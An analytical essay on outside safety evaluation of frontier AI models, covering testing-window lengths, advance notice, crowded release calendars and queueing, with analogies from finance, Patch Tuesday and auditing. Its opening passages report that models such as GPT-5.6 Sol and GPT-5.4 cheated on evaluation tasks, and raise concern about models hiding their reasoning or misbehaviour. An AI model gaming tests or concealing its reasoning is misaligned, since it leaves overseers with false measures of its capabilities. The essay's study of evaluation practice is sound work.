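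With newer models, the result can depend on how evaluators treat cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. It considered none of these a robust measurement. It still judged that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. More time might have let METR replace some of the tasks the model had cheated on, but it wouldn't by itself have settled whether future models are learning to hide misbehaviour. METR thinks that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

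Evaluators spend some of their time before launch waiting for the developer to answer questions. OpenAI took five days to answer METR's most critical questions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, half the time between METR's first access and its preliminary report. METR could test the model in the meantime, but it needed the answers to interpret its results. For example, OpenAI confirmed that it hadn't trained the model in a way that would encourage it to hide its reasoning.

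### What fits into one to three weeks

Charnock and colleagues sort evaluations by how long the evaluator has access to the model. They argue that in one to three weeks, evaluators can use basic prompting, red-teaming and public benchmarks to find obvious weaknesses and roughly gauge what the model can do. They usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones, build special software for the model or repeat failed tests. With longer access, they can do all of these and run enough repetitions for firmer statistics. A rushed evaluator may overstate a danger or miss one, and the extra time can help correct either error.

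This account seems too harsh on METR. It implies that even the best-documented evaluations were shallow, since every testing period in the table above is three weeks or less. But in its ten days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the preliminary report, METR repeated its main tests even though it had to adjust to an unfamiliar interface, because it already had its tasks and could reuse the questions and monitoring methods from its GPT-5 evaluation. The account fits Apollo's experience with Opus 4.6 much better, because Apollo needed experiments that didn't exist yet. How much an evaluator can do in two weeks depends heavily on whether its existing tests still work on the new model.

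Charnock and colleagues base their time frames on published evaluations, earlier research and discussions with experts, not on an experiment that gave evaluators the same model for different periods. They also assume that an evaluator has the same number of staff however long the access lasts, so more days mean more hours of expert work. But an evaluator might put twice as many people on a short test. That would help with reading transcripts, which several people can do at once, but much less with work like Apollo's, where the results of one experiment determine the next.

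Longer access requires more supervision from the developer's staff and may delay the launch. The evaluator may also have to start on an earlier checkpoint that differs more from the released model.

Evaluators can get around this by testing twice. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it gave outside assessors of o3 both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. An evaluator can then do the slow work on an early version and use the last few days to check whether the findings still hold. However, the final check can turn into a complete repeat with no extra days to do it, as with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Testing twice works best when the developer says early which version is final and moves the deadline if that changes.

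### Whether the windows are shrinking

Testers told Axios in July 2026 that their testing windows had shrunk, in some cases from weeks to days. They often had to share capped access too, so they couldn't run large evaluations before launch. Axios didn't say how many testers complained, or which models or developers they meant.

The table partly supports them. UK AISI tested Opus 4.5 for eight days in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 for three working days a few months later. METR's testing time fell from three weeks for GPT-5 to about ten days for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but METR judged the latter to be a low-risk incremental improvement. METR had also had short windows before, with six days for o1-preview in 2024 and seven for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. The public figures, which stop before the summer of 2026, suggest a peak in the spring and summer of 2025 more than a steady decline.

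The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers a broader comparison, based on public documents and companies' survey responses. It reports the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before launch. The table compares the July 2026 edition with an earlier one.

| Developer | Earlier edition | July 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: over 2 and up to 3 weeks | GPT-5.5: over 2 and up to 3 weeks |
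| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: over 3 and up to 5 weeks | Gemini 3.1 Pro: over 2 and up to 3 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: no duration | Claude Opus 4.7: no duration |
| xAI | Grok 4: over 5 weeks | Grok 4.1: nothing specified |
| Meta | Llama 4: no outside testing mentioned | Muse Spark: tested, no duration |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: tested, no duration | GLM 5: no outside testing commissioned |
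| DeepSeek and Alibaba | No outside testing mentioned | No outside testing mentioned |

The July edition also found no public mention of outside testing at Mistral, a French developer that the earlier comparison didn't cover.

Google's longest window became shorter, OpenAI's stayed in the same range, and xAI stopped giving a figure. Two editions are too few to show a trend, and some evaluators can get much less time than the longest window. SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5, while OpenAI reported a longest window of over two weeks for that model. xAI's five-week figure is hard to assess because the company didn't name its evaluators.

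The survey supports the complaint about caps more clearly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all said that evaluators had limits, though higher ones than ordinary customers. As far as the published comparison shows, the companies weren't asked whether several evaluators had to share one allowance.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators get short windows and limited access because they depend on companies to let them in voluntarily. The Anthropic figures fit this view. Opus 4.6 came 73 days after the company's previous flagship, while Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each came after about 55. Yet UK AISI had its shortest documented testing period with Opus 4.6, even though Anthropic's Opus line has been the most regular of the series measured earlier. These three launches show no sign that release pace affects testing time, but they are too few to rule it out.

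Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, thinks harm can begin before internal deployment, during training or internal tests. Outside testing during training would address that and relieve the pressure of the last week before launch, but it would increase the difference between the tested and released versions.

### How selective the public figures are

Someone chose to publish most of this evidence, and miclchen's list leaves out the many models that outsiders tested for an undisclosed time. The published testing periods could be unusually long or short, because developers have reason to mention generous ones and evaluators have reason to mention short ones that limited their findings.

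Evaluators who test unreleased models for OpenAI may be unable to say how long they had a model unless OpenAI agrees. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces extracts from its agreements with evaluators. Under these agreements, the terms are confidential, and so is anything an evaluator creates or discovers using an unreleased model.

OpenAI approves some detailed reports, including METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR listed the versions and documents it received without saying how long it had them. Google keeps more control. It told the Future of Life Institute that it publishes its own high-level summaries of outside testers' findings and has the final say on their content.

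Some evaluations are barely documented in public. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluation reports by date and marks those produced in partnership with a developer. It lists no partnered reports between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic launched at least eight flagship models in that period. METR was still testing models during those months. OpenAI describes METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours, or about 6 after removing successes that depended on cheating. METR's list omits that evaluation, and OpenAI's description doesn't include how long METR had access to the model.

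## How advance notice changes preparation

Few evaluators can start testing on the day a model arrives. They first have to agree on terms with the developer, reserve computing power, adapt their tasks and connect their software to the model. This setup takes up part of an access window that often lasts only one to three weeks. An evaluator who knows a model is coming can do some of this work beforehand.

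### A simple model of set-up time

An invented model helps to show how much this is worth. It has four quantities:

- W: the access window, in working days
- S: the days of set-up an evaluator needs before testing can start
- a: the share of that set-up it can do without the model
- L: the days of notice it gets before the window opens

The evaluator can do at most aS days of set-up early, and in L days it can't do more than L days' work. Notice therefore saves whichever of the two is smaller, written min(L, aS):

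Testing days = max(0, W − S + min(L, aS))

Suppose set-up takes eight days and the evaluator can do half of it without the model, so S = 8 and a = 0.5.

| Access window | No notice | 2 days' notice | 4 days' notice | 10 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0 testing days | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 days | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 days | 12 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

With a ten-day access window, four days' notice triples the testing time. More notice adds nothing, because the evaluator needs the model for the other half of the set-up. With a five-day window, the first three days of notice don't help either, because access would still run out before the evaluator could start testing. A longer window keeps adding testing time as long as set-up fits inside it, so an evaluator who already has four days' notice should prefer one more day of access to another month of notice.

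The result depends heavily on a, the share of preparation that can be done before access. This share is high when an evaluator can reuse its tests, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and low when it needs new tests based on how the model behaves, as Apollo did with Opus 4.6. If a is only 0.1, even unlimited notice raises the testing time in a ten-day window only from 2 days to 2.8.

Developers can increase a by sharing more than the date. They could send a document weeks earlier describing quirks of the interface, like the one METR ran into with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They could also provide an older checkpoint so that evaluators can try out their software. In the ten-day example, raising a from 0.25 to 0.75 doubles the testing time from four days to eight, provided the evaluator has at least six days' notice. Four more days of access would have the same effect, but would probably be harder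 for the developer to provide.

The developer also has to prepare. The blog AI Lab Watch quotes Anthropic as saying that an early collaboration with METR needed "significant science and engineering support" from the company. If the developer's engineers are busy when the testing window opens, some of the evaluator's preparation will be wasted.

No realistic notice period is long enough for the largest job, building a test suite. AI Lab Watch estimated that this takes roughly 10,000 hours, compared with about ten hours for each expert who red-teams a model. Five people working 40 hours a week would need 50 weeks. Evaluators have to build suites long before they hear about a particular launch, so S covers only the work of adapting them. To build a suite, they need some confidence that developers will keep giving them models to test. A date is more useful for red-teaming, because outside experts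 have other jobs and need to book the time.

The model overstates the benefit of notice in one way. In it, each day's notice allows a full day's set-up, but METR tells only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased AI model. If secrecy halves the number of people available to prepare, the evaluator needs eight days' notice to complete four days' set-up.

### When the date moves

Notice can also waste an evaluator's time if the evaluator keeps staff free for a model that doesn't arrive on time. Suppose four people prepare for the ten-day window above, and notice gives them four extra testing days each, or 16 person-days in total. If the developer then postpones the model by ten working days, and the four find useful work for only half of that time, they lose 20 person-days. On these figures, notice is worth having unless the chance of such a delay is above 80%. If they can find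 nothing else to do, they lose 40 person-days and the threshold falls to 40%.

This probably overstates the loss, because a day of testing before launch is scarcer than an ordinary working day. The team can also set up as soon as it hears about the model, then return to other projects until access begins. Reserved computing power and outside experts are harder to reschedule. Someone who had booked biologists for Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 would still have been waiting for the model in September.

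If a model arrives early and evaluators get one day's notice instead of four, their testing time in the ten-day window falls from six days to three. Preparing straight away also protects against this.

### Notice of company earnings

US-listed companies report their earnings every quarter, and most publish the date beforehand. Economists have measured the length of notice for tens of thousands of these reports, but nobody has a comparable record of the notice AI evaluators get before model releases.

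Boulland and Dessaint (2015), in *Announcing the Announcement*, matched 52,871 notices from 3,897 companies between 2007 and 2012 with the earnings reports that followed. Companies gave an average of 15 days' notice. The study compared each company with itself at different times, so lasting differences between companies couldn't explain the results. When a company gave ten more days' notice, 1.6% more people spoke on its conference call for investors. Internet searches for a company's ticker symbol usually rose by about 6% around an earnings report, and ten more days' notice added 2.2 percentage points to that rise.

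Share prices also reflected the news sooner. Normally about a third of the price reaction came late, but ten more days' notice cut this share to about 17%. The added benefit shrank as notice grew longer. The fitted curve implies that the first ten days of notice add 16 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to the immediate price response for each step up a ten-step scale of earnings news, and the next ten days add only 8.

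Companies choose how much notice to give, so a third factor might explain both long notice and high attendance. Boulland and Dessaint checked this using flu outbreaks near company headquarters, which can keep staff at home and delay the notice for reasons unrelated to the earnings. A ten-day delay of this kind reduced attendance on the call by 6%, close to their ordinary estimate for small companies. This is fairly good evidence that notice itself affects attendance, as long as flu doesn't reduce attendance in some other way. They found no sign that it does, but no test can rule this out.

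deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015), in *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, found weaker effects in 54,946 earnings reports from 2006 to 2011. Of their four measures of attention, two rose with notice: downloads of company filings from the regulator's website, and the speed at which analysts updated their forecasts. The other two, news articles and internet searches, did not. Their estimates imply that doubling the notice went with about 2% more downloads and with updates that came about 0.4% faster. The result for analysts only just passed a lenient test of statistical significance.

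The two papers' findings on internet searches differ, possibly because deHaan and colleagues added up searches over two weeks, while Boulland and Dessaint counted only the day of the report and the day after, which would make a brief surge easier to see.

Analysts are the closest match to contracted evaluators, because both follow a small number of companies for a living, so the 0.4% figure is rather discouraging. Boulland and Dessaint also thought that notice mattered less to analysts who were going to follow the company anyway, and they found that the effect on call attendance was three times as large at small companies, which have fewer analysts. Academics and bounty hunters, who have to decide whether a new model is worth their time, may be more like the investors who follow those small companies.

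But analysts don't face the main constraint in the set-up model. They can start reading as soon as the earnings appear, and the figures stay available. Advance notice might therefore give an evaluator several more days of testing even if it does little for an analyst. The finance research is better evidence about who pays attention to a release than about how much work they finish.

### Short notice and moved dates as warning signs

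Both papers also found that companies gave less notice of bad news. In Boulland and Dessaint's data, ten more days' notice was associated with earnings about 1.8 cents per share higher relative to analysts' forecasts. *Announcing the announcement* (Boulland and Dessaint, 2017), the journal version, keeps this conclusion. Managers were well placed to give less notice of bad news deliberately. According to deHaan and colleagues, companies set the date after the quarter had ended in 88% of cases, when most managers probably had a reasonable idea of the results.

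An AI developer could likewise give evaluators little warning of a model that it expected to do badly in safety tests. No public record of notice exists to show whether this happens. Short notice would work differently than in finance, because METR would examine the model however late it heard about it. Short notice would therefore reduce METR's preparation more than its attention. The developer may also have to arrange access before it knows its own test results. The pattern in finance was also weaker at large, closely watched companies, and every frontier developer fits that description.

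Companies almost always report earnings on the date they announce. When Boulland and Dessaint checked a sample of apparent misses, every one was a database error. Companies can be this reliable because they wait to announce the date until little can still go wrong. OpenAI's public notice for GPT-5.6 came at a similarly late stage. A developer that gave two months' notice would be making a much riskier promise than a company makes when it announces an earnings date.

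Requiring early notice might not solve this. *Information in Mandatory and Voluntary Earnings*, a study of Chinese companies, notes that findings about voluntary notice may not apply to compulsory notice, because a company may have to forecast its date before it can do so accurately. An evaluator given an inaccurate date could end up with the idle staff described above.

Johnson and So (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, found that companies that scheduled their earnings report later than expected went on to announce worse news than companies that scheduled it earlier than expected. The schedule was public weeks ahead, but share prices didn't reflect this information until the earnings came out. Options prices did adjust to the new timing, so some traders had clearly noticed the change. Boulland and Dessaint, however, found that share prices fell immediately when a company chose a late date. The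 findings are compatible if investors react at first but not by enough.

A delayed release can also be a sign of trouble, but the cause may be unrelated to safety. Google held back Gemini 3.5 Pro while its candidate models were improving too little, and a developer that found a serious danger in testing might delay a release in the same way. Evaluators should treat a delay only as a reason to ask questions.

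Outsiders can spot a delay only if they know when to expect the release. Companies report earnings every quarter, so a week's delay stands out. The same delay might be noticeable in Anthropic's fairly regular Opus line, but not among OpenAI's less predictable releases. Besides helping evaluators prepare, regular releases therefore make it harder for a developer to postpone a model without anyone asking why.

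### Notice for chosen evaluators

US law limits a listed company's ability to share news selectively. Under Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), a company that deliberately gives important non-public information to market professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, must publish it at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must publish the information promptly. The rule exempts disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of confidence, such as its lawyers, and to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information secret.

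The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the rule, has said that "notice of several days would be reasonable" for a regular quarterly report, with less for unexpected and urgent events (quoted in Boulland and Dessaint). The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, complained to the SEC that some companies still gave no warning, which it thought could disadvantage people without the means to track announcements constantly.

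By the logic of Regulation FD, a developer does nothing wrong by telling METR about a model in confidence, because METR has signed an agreement and isn't trading shares against people who know less. An academic who hears later doesn't lose money as a result, but may lose the chance to publish first.

The SEC also adopted the rule because it worried that managers would use inside information to win or keep the favour of particular analysts, who might then hesitate to criticise the company. This reason applies better to AI, because evaluators who depend on developers for access are under the same pressure. A developer that decides before each launch whom to notify can leave out an evaluator whose last report was unwelcome without having to explain why.

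Telling everyone at once, as Regulation FD requires, could work for a model's release date but not for early access, because giving everyone access would amount to launching the model. A developer could brief its contracted evaluators in confidence weeks ahead, then give everyone else several days' public notice once the date was firm. Academics and bounty hunters would still have to wait until launch day to use the model, but they could finish part of their set-up by then. In the example above, four days' public notice would let them start testing four days sooner.

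### Patch Tuesday

Software security has a longer record of fixed release dates. Microsoft used to publish security patches whenever they were ready. On 1 October 2003 it announced a switch to monthly releases, because its customers' most common request concerned the timing of patches, according to Microsoft's *10 years of update tuesdays* (2013). Patches now come out on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday. Microsoft's *Inside the MSRC* (2018) calls the schedule "mostly predictable", since an urgent fix can still come out on another day.

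System administrators, who have to install the patches on an organisation's computers without breaking anything, gain the most. Microsoft's *Reflecting on 20 years of Patch Tuesday* (2023) reports that the earlier, sporadic releases made it hard for them to install critical patches in time. With a known date, an administrator can keep staff free, prepare test machines and warn colleagues that systems will restart. None of this set-up needs the patch itself, so a is high.

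Attackers can plan around the calendar too. An attacker can compare the program before and after a patch to see what Microsoft changed and find the flaw. They can then exploit it in each organisation until it installs the patch, and can clear the day in advance as administrators do. An attacker who has found a flaw that Microsoft doesn't know about may wait until just after Patch Tuesday to use it, hoping for a month before the next regular fix.

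A 2006 critique, *Monthly Patch Release Schedules*, argues that the value of a fixed schedule depends on how a flaw became known. Waiting two weeks for the next release may do little harm if a researcher reported the flaw privately. If attackers already have the details, the wait leaves customers exposed for the sake of a date that is convenient for administrators.

Evaluators also can't tell from a known date how much work will arrive. Microsoft fixed 570 flaws in July 2026, about 620 in August and about 972 in September. Schneier (2026) quotes these figures in *Microsoft's Patching* and credits AI tools for finding so many flaws. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* that the October release passed 1,400. An administrator who had used July's total to plan for October would have faced about two and a half times as many fixes as planned,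 though they arrived on the expected day. Evaluators preparing for Google I/O likewise know the date but not how much work it will bring.

Knowing a release date in advance does not guarantee quick action. WindowsForum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the company devices in a sample had installed an update two weeks after its release. Some administrators may have been testing it first, and installation might be even slower without a schedule. But after 23 years of Patch Tuesdays, everyone involved had ample notice, so something other than short notice must have caused the delay.

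*Security Patch Management* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, 2008) models patch timing as a game between a software vendor, which chooses how often to release patches, and a customer, which chooses how often to install them. Releasing and installing both cost money, while delay leaves the customer open to attack. In the model, total costs are lowest when the two cycles match. If the vendor releases a patch every 30 days and the customer installs them every 45, both starting on day 0, patches wait 0, 15 and then 30 days before the pattern repeats. If both used a 30-day cycle, no patch would wait.

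In the model, the vendor's and customer's cycles don't necessarily match when each side considers only its own costs. Having the vendor share the customer's costs can align the cycles, but making the vendor liable for damage isn't enough by itself.

For AI evaluation, this suggests that a published timetable might not be enough if evaluators can't afford to keep up with it. A developer could share the cost of set-up by providing computing credit or engineers, but accepting that help could weaken an evaluator's independence, a problem that the customer in the patching model doesn't have. Evaluators also work with several developers at once, so an evaluator that matched its schedule to Anthropic's releases would soon be out of step with OpenAI's.

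A more basic weakness of the comparison with patches is that an administrator mainly has to install a small change to a familiar product safely, while an evaluator has to find out what a new model can do and may discover that the old tests no longer work. In the set-up model, the value of a would be much higher for the administrator, so Patch Tuesday probably makes advance notice look more useful than it would be for AI evaluators.

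### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A release date matters more when the developer can't undo the release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and made its weights public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Until the weights were public, Moonshot could change or withdraw the model, but it could not do this to copies people downloaded afterwards.

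Outside evaluators had good reason to test Kimi K3.1 Pro quickly. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's 33%.

The twelve days contained eight working days, counting launch day. An evaluator who needed the eight days of set-up assumed earlier, and had no notice before the launch, would have finished preparing just as the weights came out. With at least four days' notice of the launch, the same evaluator would have had four days to test. Knowing the date of the second release would have helped the evaluator choose which tests to run first, but it wouldn't have added any time.

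Some of the most important tests also have to wait for the weights. Anyone with them can train the model further and perhaps restore the hacking knowledge that Moonshot removed. Evaluators can't check how easy that is through an ordinary chat service. Moonshot could have let a few evaluators try it during the twelve days, by giving them the weights in confidence or running the extra training for them.

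After 4 November, evaluators could study the model without a time limit or usage cap. By then their findings could help defenders prepare, but it was too late to persuade Moonshot to keep the weights private. Even during the twelve days, a warning would have been useful only if Moonshot was willing to postpone the second release.

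## How crowded release calendars affect evaluation

Advance notice helps an evaluator prepare for a model. But most evaluators follow several developers, and preparing helps less when two other models are released in the same week.

Regular schedules don't prevent this. Suppose three developers each launch a model exactly every 60 days, and an evaluator needs ten days to test each one. If the launches fall 20 days apart, the evaluator finishes each model before the next arrives. If they fall on days 0, 2 and 5 of each cycle, the second model waits eight days for testing and the third waits fifteen. After day 30, the evaluator has nothing new to test for a month. The gaps between each developer's launches have a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0 in both cases. But the gaps in the combined calendar have a CV of 0 when the launches are evenly spaced and about 1.2 when they are bunched, which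 is more irregular than random timing.

Developers that release at different intervals will also sometimes launch close together. Suppose one developer launches on day 0 and every 60 days after that, while a second launches on day 30 and every 70 days after that. The second developer's first four launches fall 30, 20, 10 and then 0 days from the first developer's nearest launch. With many developers on unrelated timetables, the combined launches look close to random even if each timetable is regular.

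The flagship launches listed earlier show the same effect. The gaps between launches have a CV of 0.34 for Anthropic and 0.39 for OpenAI. Combining both companies' launches with Google's, from 24 February 2025 to 3 September 2026, gives a CV of 0.78. The combined gaps average 26 days but range from 2 to 75.

### November 2025 and 22 September 2026

Five models launched in 13 days in November 2025. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1 on the 12th, and xAI's Grok 4.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had followed by the 18th, according to The Day After AI's *AI Giants Release 3 Major Upgrades in One Week* (2025). GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out on the 19th and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th, according to TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025).

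Evaluators with early access faced the crowding before the launches. UK AISI already had Opus 4.5 when METR sent OpenAI its preliminary report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 14 November. An evaluator working on both models would have had to test them at the same time, even though they launched five days apart.

The September 2026 launches were even closer together. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna* that Anthropic released its model on 22 September and OpenAI released its two about an hour later. xAI's Grok 4.7 and two versions of Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6 had come out the day before. Willison expected it to take "a while" to assess them all well. Even his informal test, which asks a model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, failed twice on Opus 5.5's highest reasoning setting, after nearly 20 minutes each time.

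METR published a report on Opus 5.5 on launch day, in partnership with Anthropic. METR's public list has no report on GPT-6 Sol or Luna. METR may still have tested them, since the list also omits its work on GPT-5.4.

UK AISI had a different problem. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. If so, more staff wouldn't have helped UK AISI at that point. A hold like this could also overload UK AISI later, if US authorities finished testing several models together and it received them all at once.

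### Whether known dates make rivals cluster

When a launch date is public, rivals can schedule their own launches to match or avoid it. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters with two cheaper GPT-6* (Riley, 2026) presents OpenAI's launch as a response to Anthropic's. OpenAI can't have prepared two models in an hour, but it may have had them ready and waited for Anthropic to launch, or it may have chosen the date weeks earlier. The earlier calculation showed that the two companies' shared launch days in 2026 could easily be chance.

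The flagship launches don't show much clustering either. Five of the 21 gaps between consecutive launches are a week or less. If the three companies had chosen dates independently, and none had launched two flagships in one week, there would be about three gaps that short on average, and five or more roughly 20% of the time.

Companies may have reasons to announce news on a busy day. deHaan and colleagues concluded that managers try to announce bad earnings when they expect less attention, though they sometimes misjudge when that is. For example, managers released more bad news on Fridays, even though investors paid as much attention then as on other weekdays. An AI developer with an embarrassing system card might similarly prefer to release it in a crowded week. A developer with an impressive model would usually prefer a quiet week, unless it wanted to draw attention away from a rival.

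The few launches with dates known in advance show no consistent pattern in whether competitors release models around the same time. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on the day OpenAI had announced for GPT-5.6. The date of Google's May 2026 I/O conference had been public for much longer, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic launched a flagship within a week of Gemini 3.5 Flash.

If developers announced their release dates earlier, they would have more chance to avoid releasing at the same time, but a developer that had already promised a date would find it harder to change it. Evaluators may be the first to notice a clash, because several developers tell them about unreleased models. Their confidentiality agreements could prevent them from warning either company.

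### How long models wait in a queue

The mathematician John Kingman published an approximation in 1961 for how long work waits in a queue. For an evaluator who tests one model at a time, it is:

Average wait ≈ (ρ / (1 − ρ)) × ((ca² + cs²) / 2) × τ

- τ (tau) is the average time an evaluation takes.
- ρ (rho) is the share of the time that the evaluator is busy, which equals τ divided by the average gap between releases.
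- ca is the CV of the gaps between releases.
- cs is the CV of the time that evaluations take.

The wait is the time between a model's arrival and the start of its evaluation. According to lecture notes from Technion, an Israeli university, congestion in this formula has two causes: how busy the server (here, the evaluator) is, and how much the arrivals and the work per evaluation vary. Regular releases reduce only the variation in arrivals.

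Suppose an evaluation takes ten days on average and cs² is 0.5. A ca² of 1 corresponds to random releases. A ca² of 0.1 means a CV of about 0.32, which is slightly more regular than Anthropic's flagship releases.

| Releases | Average gap | ρ | ca² | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 12.5 days | 0.80 | 1 | 4 × 0.75 × 10 = 30 days |
| Regular | 12.5 days | 0.80 | 0.1 | 4 × 0.30 × 10 = 12 days |
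| Regular, faster | 11 days | 0.91 | 0.1 | 10 × 0.30 × 10 = 30 days |
| Irregular, faster | 11 days | 0.91 | 1 | 10 × 0.75 × 10 = 75 days |

When releases come every 12.5 days on average, spacing them regularly cuts the wait from 30 days to 12. But if the pace then rises by 14%, to one release every 11 days, the wait goes back up to 30 days. The evaluator has much less spare time to catch up, so the first part of the formula, ρ / (1 − ρ), rises from 4 to 10.

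Regular launches matter little to an evaluator with plenty of spare time, but more to a busy one. For the combined flagships of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between launches (ca²) is about 0.61. If an evaluator spent ten days on each model, the average wait before starting an evaluation would be about three days, and regular launches would shorten it by less than two days. If each evaluation took 20 days, the average wait would be about 34 days, and regular launches would cut it to about 19.

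An evaluator who works with only one developer benefits directly from that developer's regular timetable. An evaluator who works with ten developers gets the same benefit only if their combined launches are regular, because ten regular but unrelated timetables may be little better than random dates.

A single team could not keep up if it tested every release. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) uses an unofficial tracker of 223 releases from ten labs, including many releases that the flagship count leaves out. With one release every four days and ten days per evaluation, the team would have a ρ of 2.5. Kingman's formula doesn't apply once ρ reaches 1, because the backlog keeps growing. At 2.5, it would grow even if the releases were evenly spaced.

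### When testing can't wait

The formula also assumes each gap between releases is independent of the one before, which isn't true if companies respond to each other's launches or follow timetables that gradually move in and out of alignment. It gives a long-run average, but the pace of AI releases may change before the queue stabilizes.

A bigger problem is that it assumes the work can wait. Pre-launch testing usually can't, because the access window closes whether or not the evaluator has finished. Crowding then reduces testing instead of delaying it.

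Suppose four people have two models to test, each with an access window of ten working days. If the windows don't overlap, each model gets 40 person-days of work. If they overlap completely, each gets 20, but moving one window by a week raises that to 30. Even a small change by one developer can therefore help the evaluation of both models, if it comes before the evaluator assigns staff.

Evaluators can more realistically wait after launch, when academics usually begin, but a long wait still makes the results less valuable. An average wait of 30 days would use up about half the typical gap between Claude Opus releases before testing started.

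### Investors and analysts on busy days

Companies that report earnings on the same day compete for investors' attention. Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2009), in *Driven to Distraction*, found that when many other companies report on the same day, a company's share price reacts less to its earnings at first and moves more afterwards. The figures below come from the working version, Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2007), and may differ slightly from the published ones.

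The data covers US quarterly earnings reports from 1995 to 2004. The average day had about 121 reports, but one day in ten had 290 or more. For each quarter, the researchers sorted reports into ten groups by how far earnings beat or missed forecasts, and separately into ten groups by how many companies reported that day. They then compared the share returns of companies with the best and worst earnings surprises.

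| | Quietest days | Busiest days |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in returns over the first two trading days | 7.07 percentage points | 5.67 |
| Further difference over the next 60 trading days | 2.81 | 7.41 |

After the researchers allowed for company size, analyst coverage, day of the week and other factors, the immediate price reaction was about 20% weaker on the busiest days, and trading volume also responded less. The later price movement was larger, which fits better with investors needing more time to take in the news than with busy-day earnings containing less information. Less informative earnings should have made the later movement smaller too.

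Hirshleifer and colleagues also found that reports from other industries were more distracting than reports from the same industry. This makes the result less worrying for AI, because two new models are more like reports from the same industry. An evaluator can run the same tests on both models and compare them directly, and may already have the software running. Reusing tests and software saves less time when one model behaves oddly and needs new experiments.

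Financial analysts resemble professional evaluators more closely than investors as a group do. *Concurrent Earnings Announcements and Analysts' Information Production* (Driskill, Kirk and Tucker, 2019) examines analysts who had two or more of their companies reporting earnings on the same day. These analysts were less likely to issue a prompt forecast than analysts with only one company reporting. As the number of reports rose, their prompt forecasts became less thorough, and they were slower to recommend shares and asked fewer questions on companies' conference calls. So crowding affects specialists too, even when they already know the companies well.

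Busy analysts also concentrated on companies about which plenty of information was already available. AI evaluators doing the same would spend a crowded month on OpenAI and Anthropic and neglect developers that publish less. METR's list fits this pattern, with three evaluations done without company involvement in the first half of 2025, all of DeepSeek or Qwen models, and none since. But crowding may not be the reason, because METR's later reports depend on agreements with developers and it has spent months on broader risk assessments.

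Some analysts make several forecasts in one day. *Why and How Do Analysts Make Multiple Forecasts in a Day?* (Lin and Zhang, 2024) links this practice to heavier workloads and to companies reporting at the same time, and cites earlier research that such forecasts are less accurate. An evaluator who publishes on three models at once could also be less accurate, particularly if the same few people have to read all the transcripts.

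### Auditors in the busy season

Auditing is a good case for testing whether predictability solves crowding, because auditors know years ahead when their busy season will be. Most companies end their financial year in December, so audit firms have to check many sets of accounts in the following months. Audit reports also have deadlines, as pre-launch evaluations do.

In *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, López and Peters (2012) examined 8,384 annual sets of accounts from 2006 to 2009. Companies with December year-ends had larger abnormal accruals (accounting adjustments bigger than a company's business would normally explain) and were more likely to meet or beat certain earnings targets. Both can be signs that managers made the accounts look better than they should have and the auditor allowed it. These associations were stronger when more of the auditor's clients had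 the same year-end.

The accounts don't show directly how carefully anyone checked them, and companies with December year-ends may differ in other ways. In *Auditors’ Responses to Workload Imbalance and the Impact on Audit Quality*, Heo, Kwon and Tan studied 1,016 Korean audits from 2014, using the fieldwork dates and staff hours that Korean law requires audit firms to disclose. They counted a date as busy if more than 20% of a firm's clients had audits under way. Audits in these busy periods had larger unexplained accruals and more misstatements, and firms gave them fewer hours from senior auditors.

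Doing some of the audit work before year-end reduced the damage. But audit firms did no more early work for busy-season clients than for others, even though they knew the rush was coming. For an AI evaluator, the nearest equivalent is testing an early checkpoint, which is possible only if the developer provides one. Predictable release dates may therefore help little unless someone also spreads the work out differently.

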